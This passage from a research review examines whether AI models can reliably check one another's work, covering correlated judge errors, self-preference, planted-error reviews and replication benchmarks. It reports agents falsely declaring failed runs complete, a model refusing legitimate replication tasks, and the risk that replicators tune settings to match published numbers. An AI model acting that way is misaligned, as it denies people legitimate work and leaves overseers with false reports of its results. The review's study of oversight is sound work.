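Kohli directly measured the correlation between errors, which the formula for effective votes requires. The panel of nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the MNLI and SNLI tests, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three tests, and their most common label counted as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two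 AI answers. Each test had 1,000 items.

| Test | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Predicted majority with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

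The majority vote never clearly beat the best single judge. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges raised the panel's accuracy. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates inferred from the votes themselves, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual result and the one predicted for independent judges.

The panel is still useful, because nobody can identify the best judge without a set of known answers. The average judge on MNLI was right 67.5% of the time, so taking a vote is 4.5 percentage points more accurate than picking a judge at random.

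Unanimous answers were also less reliable than they appeared. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Some of the panel's errors are disputable, however. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, but on average 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer. On 22 of these items, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the label that counted as correct. Disputed labels can make judges' errors look more correlated than they are. They probably don't fully explain the correlation, though, because it was highest on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't depend on a vote.

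Kohli also compared the judges with panels of ten human labels. These panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, which implies error correlations of only 0.08 to 0.16. But this comparison favours the humans, because Kohli simulated the panels by drawing from pooled labels, without following individual annotators, and used those same labels to determine the correct answer. If most annotators shared a misconception, it would count as correct, and models that didn't share it would be marked wrong.

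A panel of models can do better than its best member even when the members' errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models check 12,726 labels for online shopping products, for example by judging whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. Each model used three prompts, which made 21 judge configurations. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, so together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The majority was still right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration.

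That lead may be partly an artefact of how the products were labelled. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label for 88.9% of the products without human review because the panel agreed with it. Their audit of 400 such products implies that about 2.4% of these labels are wrong. The panel was marked right on all the wrong labels, and a single judge that had correctly disagreed was marked wrong. Correcting the labels would lower the panel's score by about 2 points and might raise the best judge's.

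The audit did support trusting unanimous votes on this task. An expert found no errors among 100 products on which all 21 configurations agreed, which suggests that the true error rate is below about 3%. The 9.1% in Kohli's study came from a harder task with more disputed answers, so an overseer can't assume that the error rate for unanimous votes on one task will hold on another.

### Why models err together

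Some items may be hard for every model. Two unrelated students both tend to get the hardest question on an exam wrong, and this alone makes their errors correlate.

Kohli tested this explanation by sorting the MNLI items into three levels of difficulty, based on how much the human annotators disagreed, and shuffling each judge's errors among the items within each level. This preserves every judge's error rate at each level but breaks any other link between the judges' errors. The mean correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for humans explains only a small part of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

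These controls can't rule out that some items are easy for people but hard for current models. Such items would produce the remaining correlation, and how developers build the models would then have to explain it.

Different models may make the same mistakes because they share training data. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a common mistake in that text could reach all of them. Another possible cause is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and may pass on its errors. To limit the influence of distillation, Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers when they measured the effect of accuracy, though this does not rule out distillation from a competitor's model.

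Similar training methods may matter too. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and similarity among models further trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis suggests that an unusual architecture may not be enough to make a model's errors differ from those of other models. Kohli found that asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference.

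None of these researchers changed a model's data or training while keeping everything else fixed, so they can't tell how much each cause contributes. Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would need a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

The evidence on model families is also mixed. In Kohli's MNLI test, the mean correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. This difference is uncertain because there were only two same-family pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

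Scarinci and colleagues report a larger difference, with an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In their study, though, "within a family" means the same model with a different prompt, so the correlation between two different models was about two-thirds as high as a model's correlation with itself. Using three models with one prompt each still gave better results than using one model with three prompts, with average accuracy of 91.8% compared with 89.9%.

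### From short questions to research

Most of these tasks are short questions with a fixed set of answers, while a research project can go wrong in many more ways. But the coding agents in the launch experiment wrote whole programs that each produced 241 outputs per input, and in more than half of the pairs of faulty programs, both programs still failed on exactly the same inputs.

Different models can also give similar answers on open-ended tasks. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than different people's do. Similar ideas are not errors in themselves, but two agents that choose the same study design will share its flaws.

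The panel correlations also combine misses with false alarms, whereas a cross-check depends on how often the checker misses an error that the author has made. The correlation can also vary with the kind of item. On MNLI, the nine judges were worth 2.40 effective votes when neither sentence implied or contradicted the other, but 1.85 when the sentences contradicted each other. If the average correlation of 0.39 applied to misses, the two checkers in the earlier example would leave a residual error of 3.4%, compared with 1.8% if they were independent.

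Developers have replaced most of the models in these studies. Ron and colleagues used models from early 2026, but the judge panels used older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If models' mistakes continue to become more similar as accuracy improves, newer models will make fewer errors, but those errors will be more strongly correlated.

If two models each err on 20% of tasks, with a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 12% of tasks, so the second repeats 60% of the first one's errors. If two better models each err on 5% of tasks, with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on only about 3% of tasks, but the second still repeats 62% of the first one's errors. The better pair shares far fewer errors in total, but its second model doesn't catch a larger share of the first one's errors.

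## Experiments in which one model reviews another's work

An experimenter who knows which answers are wrong can have one model review another's work and count the reviewer's misses and false alarms separately. The panel correlations in the last section combined the two.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 openly available models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku and school mathematics to graduate-level science questions. Each model solved the problems and also judged whether its own and other models' answers were correct. The main comparisons use 21 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, that were trained further after their initial training on text.

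### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues score each pairing of a solver and a checker by its verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − solver's accuracy.

In the earlier example with one checker, the agent gets 80 of 100 answers right, and the checker accepts 72 of the correct answers and six of the wrong ones. Of the 78 accepted answers, 92.3% are correct, which is 12.3 percentage points higher than the agent's original 80%.

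A checker's accuracy can be a poor guide to its gain:

| Checker | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Right verdicts per 100 | Accepted answers that are correct | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the earlier examples | 30% | 10% | 86 | 92.3% | 12.3 points |
| Stricter | 10% | 30% | 74 | 96.6% | 16.6 points |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 80 | 80.0% | 0 |

The stricter checker gives fewer right verdicts than one that accepts everything, but the answers it accepts are far more reliable.

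The measure assumes that the solver keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, and it leaves out the cost of the extra attempts. The stricter checker accepts 58% of answers instead of 78%, so the solver needs 1.7 attempts on average instead of 1.3. The added cost is negligible for a school maths problem but can be substantial for a research question, for which Kirgis and colleagues budgeted $3,000 for a single attempt.

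Extra attempts are also useless on problems the solver never gets right. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that a small Llama model almost never solved 44 of 128 maths problems, however often it tried. Lu and colleagues found that their measure predicted fairly well which of 144 pairings improved most with up to ten attempts per problem. If flagged answers go to human experts instead of back to the solver, the gain still measures how much more reliable accepted answers are than unchecked ones.

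### Checks within and across families

Checking helped least when models reviewed their own answers, slightly more when they reviewed answers from other models in their family, and most when they reviewed answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept a wrong answer from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to accept one from another family.

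Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from checking their answers again because they already check them while solving the problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Reasoning training made the Qwen models better at solving problems and at checking answers from other model families, but more likely to miss errors in their own answers.

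For 12 of the models, Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the texts of two models' solutions were. The more similar the solver's and checker's solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted, and the smaller the gain from checking another family. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards solutions that look like the checker's own. However, shared misconceptions would produce the same pattern, because two models with the same misconception write similar solutions and neither detects the mistake.

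Some of the advantage of checking models from other families comes from differences in how often the solver is wrong. Verifier gain can't exceed the solver's error rate, so a model that is right 95% of the time can add at most 5 points by checking itself, and its remaining errors are probably hard ones. The same model could add up to 50 points by checking a solver that is right half the time, partly by catching easy mistakes. Lu and colleagues averaged over solvers of very different accuracy, so their results don't show how much the checker's family matters when solvers are equally accurate.

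They also define model families more narrowly than this report does. They count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as two families, although one company developed both, and they treat DeepSeek models built from Qwen models as a third. Some of the "cross-family" checks were therefore between closely related models, which probably understates the benefit of a truly different checker.

Checking helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, where a checker can test an answer without finding it from scratch. To check a completed Sudoku grid, for example, it only has to go over the rows, columns and boxes. Checking helped less with factual questions, because a checker that doesn't know the fact can't recognise a wrong answer. Research contains both kinds of claim. A checker can test whether a mathematical object has the properties its author claims, but it can't tell when a Californian county adopted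 postal voting unless it knows or can look up the date.

### Do models favour their own work?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than equally good output from other models. It is hard to measure because a model's own answers may really be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early measurements for this reason, because a judge that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may be right. To account for this difficulty, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a model gives its own answer with a separate "gold" judgment of that answer's quality.

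A judge that is lenient towards all reviewers can also appear to favour those from its own model family. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers search real scientific papers for inserted errors, and three judges, one each from the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, decide whether a reviewer found the error. To separate leniency from self-preference, one of the proposed tests looks at cases in which only one judge credits the reviewer. Without self-preference, that judge should come from the reviewer's own family about a third of the time.

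The evidence on whether models favour their own text is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that they do, even when they judge against a list of specific criteria. Familiarity does not fully explain this preference. Among the outputs most predictable to each judge, the self-preference ratio (where 1 means no preference) was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, though only 1.03 on a health benchmark. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds no detectable preference for a model's own text in data from an earlier study of models favouring model-written text.

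Telling a judge who wrote something also affects the rating it gives. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to another model, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels bias ratings in both directions. An overseer can easily prevent this by starting a new session and hiding the author's identity, but this will not help the reviewer catch mistakes it would have made itself.

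### Planted errors in code and documents

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and then, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each. Ten review arrangements with 90 sessions each made 900 sessions in total. Song distinguishes four ways in which a reviewer can be independent:

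- **Context:** the reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work.
- **Time:** it reviews the work once, with no memory of earlier rounds.
- **Structure:** it has no subordinate role that might make it defer to the author.
- **Model:** it is a different model from the author.

The table shows six of the arrangements. The reviewers in new sessions received only the finished work, not the original request. F1 combines the two percentages before it and is high only if both are high.

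| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second pass in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

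Most of these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.4 did not score significantly higher than Claude in a new session, and a new session was not significantly better than the original one. Only the second pass in the same session differed significantly from the new session, and it was worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, and when it was also given the original request, it found only 20% of the errors.

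The clearest benefit came from combining reviews by different models. Two Claude reviews, each done in a new session, together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 (56.7%). The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.0.

However, two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces where every session succeeded, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not significant. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it differs from Claude or because it is better at finding these errors, and Song's design can't separate the two explanations.

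The result also depends on which sessions are compared. The three rounds of Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all combinations, the mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and the Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The headline figures are the highest in each range and differ by 14 points, but the lowest figures differ by about as much.

Song's audit of the data found more serious problems. In one round of same-session reviews, 92% of the descriptions of findings also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced them and excluded the round. The remaining Claude reviews have no raw output to check against. The program that matched findings to planted errors gave credit for any finding that named the right line. It may also have undercounted findings in English, the language of 20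 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first round. Song's partial check on public data from another benchmark found almost no difference between mixed and same-model pairs (0.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2).

### Capability and cost

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of a reviewer's ability from the effect of its being a different model from the author, because it tests every pairing of two models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for 116 competition problems. A reviewer then read each program, without running it, and submitted either the original or a corrected version.

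| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Programs fixed | Programs broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |

GPT-5.5's reviews failed to improve Claude's programs and broke 13 that worked, so a different model is not always the better reviewer. Claude's reviews of GPT-5.5's programs helped a great deal, although one fix only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test program from reading the answer. Claude alone still solved slightly more problems for about half the money. In these results, the relative strength of the two models matters more than whether they differ.

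These reviewers could rewrite the work, so a false alarm could directly damage correct work. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, separated reviewing from revising. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the solver got one chance to revise each rejected answer. As reviewer, the same model caught 41 of the 48 wrong answers but also rejected 18 of the 52 correct ones, the opposite of self-preference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b caught only 27 wrong answers but rejected one correct answer.

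After revision, the other family's reviews raised accuracy from 52% to 64%. Self-review raised it to 58%, but neither that improvement nor the difference between the two reviewers is significant. The solver kept its answer after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections and changed the other three from right to wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems, rejected only two answers. Its reviews changed no result but doubled the number of tokens (the units of text that models process).

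The ranking reverses if human experts settle the rejections. At the earlier prices of 2 for an AI check and 100 for a human one, self-review would cost 61 per answer and leave 7% of all answers wrong but accepted. Review by gpt-oss-20b would cost 30 and leave 21%. To get that down to 7%, the experts would also have to review two-thirds of the accepted answers, which would raise the cost to 78 and make the stricter self-reviewer cheaper. This comparison is somewhat unfair to gpt-oss-20b, because Tanveer counted the 16% of its reviews that were unreadable as acceptances.

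An overseer with a fixed budget can also use it for more attempts by the author, a second author, or more checks. In Iyengar's tests, the best choice depended on the budget, the models and the checker. Every fixed rule did at least 2.5 percentage points worse than the best choice in at least one setting. Planning from a small set of tasks with known answers came within 0.8 points of the best choice in every setting.

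Adding judges can make accepted answers less reliable. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and a single judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 72.7% of the accepted answers are correct. If a majority vote of several judges raises those acceptance rates to 90% and 36%, the share falls to 71.4%, because the acceptance rate for wrong answers has grown by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones. Iyengar found that this happened with real judges on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

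### What both reviewers miss

The results for Song's mixed pair are consistent with the high error correlations in the previous section, though they may seem to contradict them. Claude missed 94 of the 150 planted errors in its best round, and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, about 54 errors would have been missed by both models. The actual number was 65, which gives a correlation of about 0.31, close to the 0.33 to 0.44 that Kohli measured for panels of judges.

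GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the planted errors but only 31% of those that Claude had missed. That was still 29 errors, whereas a second Claude review found only eight of the errors missed by the first. GPT-5.4's higher detection rate explains some of this difference, but the second Claude review would have found at least 18 of them if its misses had been independent of the first review's.

The remaining errors were hard for other models too. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 85 to 87. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A second model family can therefore be worth paying for, even though a third adds little and many errors get past them all.

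### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors make misses easy to count, but they may not resemble the errors in real work, which the author failed to notice while writing. Claude deliberately planted the errors in Song's experiment, so they may have been easier for Claude to catch in review than its own mistakes would be.

Software projects are a good source of real, known errors because users later find many of the bugs that reviewers missed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested agents on a set of such bugs. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the code was adopted, and the other half were found afterwards. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second, counting only its top five findings. Humans and the agent together would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs, compared with 50% for humans alone. The older Claude Opus 4.6 found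 47.7% on its own, so miss rates measured on earlier models can go out of date quickly. However, the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has discovered, and the agents did worse on large industrial projects.

Official tests can also identify real errors. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) runs coding agents' patches through the tests that the software's developers use to decide whether a problem is fixed. In one example, an agent had to make a database query reject any value other than true or false. Its patch changed the right part of the code and came with a new test, but it would still accept the number 1. To see the mistake, a reviewer has to know that Python treats 1 as equal to true.

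Most research has neither later bug reports nor official tests. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026), an agent from one company reviewed 20 answers that another company's agent had written about a real codebase. The answers contained no planted errors. A third AI system judged that eight of the reviews raised a point that would have substantially improved the answer. That is 40%, with a wide 95% interval of 19% to 64% because there were so few cases. Nobody knew how many errors the answers contained, so the reviewer's miss rate can't be calculated.

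Xu and Chen also found that their software could record a clean review when the reviewer had received only 1% of the text. In Tanveer's experiment, unreadable reviews counted as acceptances, and Song at first scored 14 failed sessions as reviews with no findings. An overseer who counts failed or incomplete reviews as clean can accept research that no reviewer has read in full.

Most of the reviewers in these experiments only had to read. A reviewer of research may also need to collect data or run an experiment, as in the election and vitamin D cases, and the review then takes almost as much work as the original research.

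## Tests of AI agents on reproducing and auditing research

Besides reading a finished paper, agents can check it by repeating its calculations or searching the records of how the research was done. If their verdicts were reliable enough, an overseer could accept or reject research without asking a person to repeat the check. Several teams have tested agents on both kinds of check, using published studies or research with known errors.

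### Replicating published experiments

In *PaperBenchX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to replicate 93 published experiments in fields including antenna design, photonics, chemistry, biology and robotics. For each task, an agent received the paper, a description of the experiment to repeat, and the field's specialist software. It had 4 to 72 hours to submit code that would regenerate the evidence for the paper's claim. The evaluators then deleted the agent's outputs, ran its code from scratch without internet access, and scored only what that run produced.

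Each attempt was scored against a hidden list of criteria, typically 38 per task. An agent's partial score is the weighted share of criteria it met, averaged over all tasks. Its full rate is the share of tasks it fully replicated, which required a score above 90%. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial score of 59.08%, but it fully replicated 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%). None of the ten models fully replicated 71 of the tasks.

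| Model | Partial score | Full rate | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 14.0% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12.9% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9.7% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7.5% | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.5% | 7.5% | 59.9% | 57.5% | 41.1% |
| Average of all ten models | 49.3% | 8.6% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 42.9% |

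The last three columns divide the criteria by stage. Modelling covers how the agent set up the experiment, execution covers whether the software ran properly and to completion, and validation covers whether the processed results support the paper's claim. Validation was the weakest stage for every model, and it matters most to a checker because it is where the agent's results are used as evidence for or against the claim. Agents scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution in 304 attempts, but only 53 of those attempts were full replications. On a task about a component that couples light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution but 41.9% for validation.

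An agent can lose marks for a missing record and still reach the right conclusion about the claim, so these scores are not rates of correct verdicts, and the full rate may understate how often agents would judge a paper correctly. The ranking at the top is also uncertain, because GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by less than a point and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the criteria that required scientific judgement, including those for its own attempts and GPT-6 Astra's. Fable 5.1 also refused 11 of the 93 tasks, and the evaluators substituted Opus 5 on those. An overseer who relied only on Fable 5.1 would have had no check on those tasks.

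Agents did worse in an older test, *PRBench* (2026), which contains 30 replication tasks from physics research groups at Peking University. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that no agent in that test replicated a paper from start to finish.

### What a failed replication shows

When an agent fails to replicate a claim, the claim may be wrong, the paper may leave out something essential, or the agent may not be good enough. In PaperBenchX, the agent is almost always at fault, because experts wrote and successfully ran their own replication before admitting each task, first while building the task and again from a clean copy of the software. GPT-6 Astra's 80 failures are therefore not evidence against those 80 papers.

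An overseer checking new research has no expert replication to compare with. Suppose that, as in the earlier examples, an agent delivers 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and humans review every claim that a second agent fails to replicate. If the second agent fails to replicate all the wrong claims and 86% of the correct ones, as GPT-6 Astra did, humans must review 20 wrong claims and 69 correct ones. The second agent saves them 11 reviews but has to attempt 100 replications, and GPT-6 Astra's attempts took about six hours each. If a human check costs 100 units, as before, this saves money only if each attempted replication costs less than about 11 units.

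A successful replication is much more informative than a failed one. PaperBenchX contains no claims known to be false, so it can't measure how often an agent would "replicate" a false claim. If agents did so for 1% of false claims, a success would raise the odds that a claim is correct from 4:1 to 56:1, while a failure would lower them only to about 3.5:1. With agents at this level, an overseer could reasonably skip human review of some replicated claims, but should treat claims that fail to replicate as unchecked.

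The 1% is a guess. If wrong claims passed 5% of the time, a successful replication would raise the odds only to 11 to 1. The rate could be higher than 1% because agents in PaperBenchX could see the values reported in the paper. Rerunning their code exposes an agent that merely copied the published number, but an agent could still adjust its settings until the calculation gives that number, so a replicator should not see the original answer.

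In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed one results figure from a paper and gave an agent an hour to recreate it from the rest of the paper. They did this for 310 figures. They argue that replication is inherently underspecified, because a paper is a compressed account of the research and the replicator has to work out what is missing. Many of the original experiments were also too large to run in an hour, so the agent had to run a smaller version. The recreated figure can therefore differ from the original because of the smaller scale or a wrong guess about a missing detail, even if the original result is sound.

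Training can make a replicator better. Falck and colleagues trained a small model, Faraday, to direct a coding agent based on GPT-5.5. On scientific papers outside its training set, Faraday scored 8% higher on average than GPT-5.5 working without it, and 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8. The developers ran this evaluation themselves, with a judge also based on GPT-5.5. Human experts tended to agree with the judge in the comparisons they ranked.

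An agent's own account is a poor guide to whether a replication succeeded. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a test on 97 scientific workflows in which the best agents finished 20. Three-quarters of the failed runs in one coding tool, Claude Code, ended with a message that the work was complete. An overseer who trusted those messages would count failures as passes, so a person or program has to rerun the agent's code and inspect the output.

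### Human teams with and without AI

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) compared agents' work directly with people's. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which met at seven events between February and November 2024. Each team had seven hours to check a published study in economics, political science or psychology. The teams had to reproduce selected results by running the original code on the original data, find coding errors, and propose two further analyses to test whether the results were robust. In the terms used here, the first task was a rerun, not a replication.

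The 33 human-only teams could not use AI, while the 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. The 35 AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article or look at the data or code. They uploaded everything to ChatGPT and followed its instructions. If ChatGPT could not run the analysis itself, they could run its code on their own computers.

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
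|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The organisers had already reproduced every selected result with only small adjustments, such as changing file paths, so the AI-led teams' 63% failure rate was another measure of the checker's weakness. The AI-led approach also did not save human time, because people were present throughout and even its successful reproductions took more than twice as long as those of the human-only approach.

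The AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as the human-only teams but found fewer major errors (errors that could affect the study's claims). After adjustment for differences between teams and events, the gap was about one major error per team (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). An overseer who judged the teams only by whether they reproduced the results would have missed this gap, because rerunning a flawed analysis repeats its mistakes.

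It is unclear why assistance had this effect. People may have relied on ChatGPT to notice problems, or may have tried less hard because they felt less responsible for the outcome. Some participants later said in discussion groups that human expertise was still needed to find subtle errors, but by then they knew the experiment's main results. The experiment had too few teams to establish whether experience with AI tools made a difference.

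Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of false errors that teams reported. This is weak evidence that AI-led teams report no more false errors than human-only teams, because the confidence interval runs from 0.7 fewer per team to 1.2 more, which is wide given that the average across all teams was only 0.68. The AI-led teams' clearest weakness was overlooking real errors.

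The human teams did not do well either. Across all three groups, teams missed an average of 85% of the errors already known to the organisers. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials of peer review in which reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters inserted. The earlier calculations assumed that a human expert settles every dispute correctly. That may be fair when the expert knows which number is in dispute, but a person looking for unknown errors within a day will miss many of them.

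These results describe the models of 2024, as the teams used ChatGPT with GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Today's agents can open the files and run the code themselves. On the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, a test in which agents rerun released research code, Gusev and Bernal Neira report a top score of 21% in 2024, whereas a late-2025 model reached 78%. The 37% figure is therefore out of date as an estimate of how often AI can rerun a study. However, CORE-Bench doesn't test whether an agent can find mistakes in the code, or whether a person working with an agent overlooks more of them.

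A successful automatic rerun can replace only part of a human check, and that part is fairly cheap. Brodeur and colleagues cite average costs of about $365 per study across ten economics journals and $750 per article at the American Economic Association.

### Concerns that arise during replication

Replication can also produce criticism. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 replicate calculations from 111 published physics papers, with roughly two to four hours for each. All the papers used Quantum ESPRESSO, a free program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. Huang asked the agent only to replicate each paper's results, but it also raised 88 concerns about the methods or results of 47 papers (42%).

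The agent did better on these calculations than the PaperBenchX scores might suggest. Of 571 numerical claims, it reproduced 75.8% to within 5% of the published value and 83.2% to within 10%. But it chose which claims to attempt, and it worked in a favourable field, computational materials science, which also had the highest average partial score of the 12 research areas in PaperBenchX (84%, compared with 34% for radio-frequency filters). Only 6 of the 111 papers had every attempted claim match within the tolerance the agent had set itself.

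In some early runs, the agent gave up because it wrongly concluded that the software could not do a calculation. Huang added two short text files about the software and a rule that the agent must consult them before declaring anything impossible. In a comparison on 15 papers, the agent no longer made this mistake. So an agent's failure may result from missing instructions that a person can supply once and reuse for every later check.

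About 96 of the 571 claims differed from the published value by more than 10%, but a difference alone doesn't show which number is wrong. For tungsten disulfide, the agent calculated a gap between two energy levels of 429 thousandths of an electronvolt, while the paper reported 571. The agent's result for a control, the related material molybdenum disulfide, agreed with the same paper to within 2%, which makes a general fault in its method unlikely. Experiments put the gap in tungsten disulfide at 400 to 410, much closer to the agent's figure.

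That is the only example for which Huang reports support from experiment. Another concern is convincing without further testing, because the paper gave a binding energy more than a thousand times larger than is plausible. But Huang doesn't say how many of the 88 concerns are correct, and no independent expert assessed them as a set. The 42% is therefore the share of papers the agent raised concerns about, not the share that contain errors. The concerns also vary widely in seriousness. Huang classifies 21 of the 88 as errors in the paper, and others as biases, omissions or limits of the method.

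The same model replicated 12 of the papers again on a separate computer, and the two runs raised at least one substantive concern of the same type on only five of them. Even full agreement would have been weak confirmation of the concerns, because both runs used the same model.

Huang argues that most of these concerns come from doing the calculations rather than from reading. By the original count, 85 of the 88 appeared only after the agent had run something. That share fell to 72% when AI judges recoded the cases from the agent's notes without seeing the original codes, because the judges found the substance of 22 more concerns in notes written before any calculation. The study is also not a fair test of reviewers who only read, because nobody had asked the agent for criticism while it was reading, and peer reviewers had presumably caught many of the more visible errors before publication.

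Calculations can also prevent false alarms. In a longer test, Huang had an agent examine a 2016 paper on very small transistors made from single-layer sheets of arsenic or antimony. The agent suspected that the paper's standard method underestimated a property called the band gap, and that a larger gap would make the transistor switch more sharply. A better calculation gave a gap 69% larger, but the current through the switched-on transistor fell by only 4%, and the switching became slightly less sharp. The agent withdrew its prediction, which a critic that could only read the paper might have reported as a flaw.

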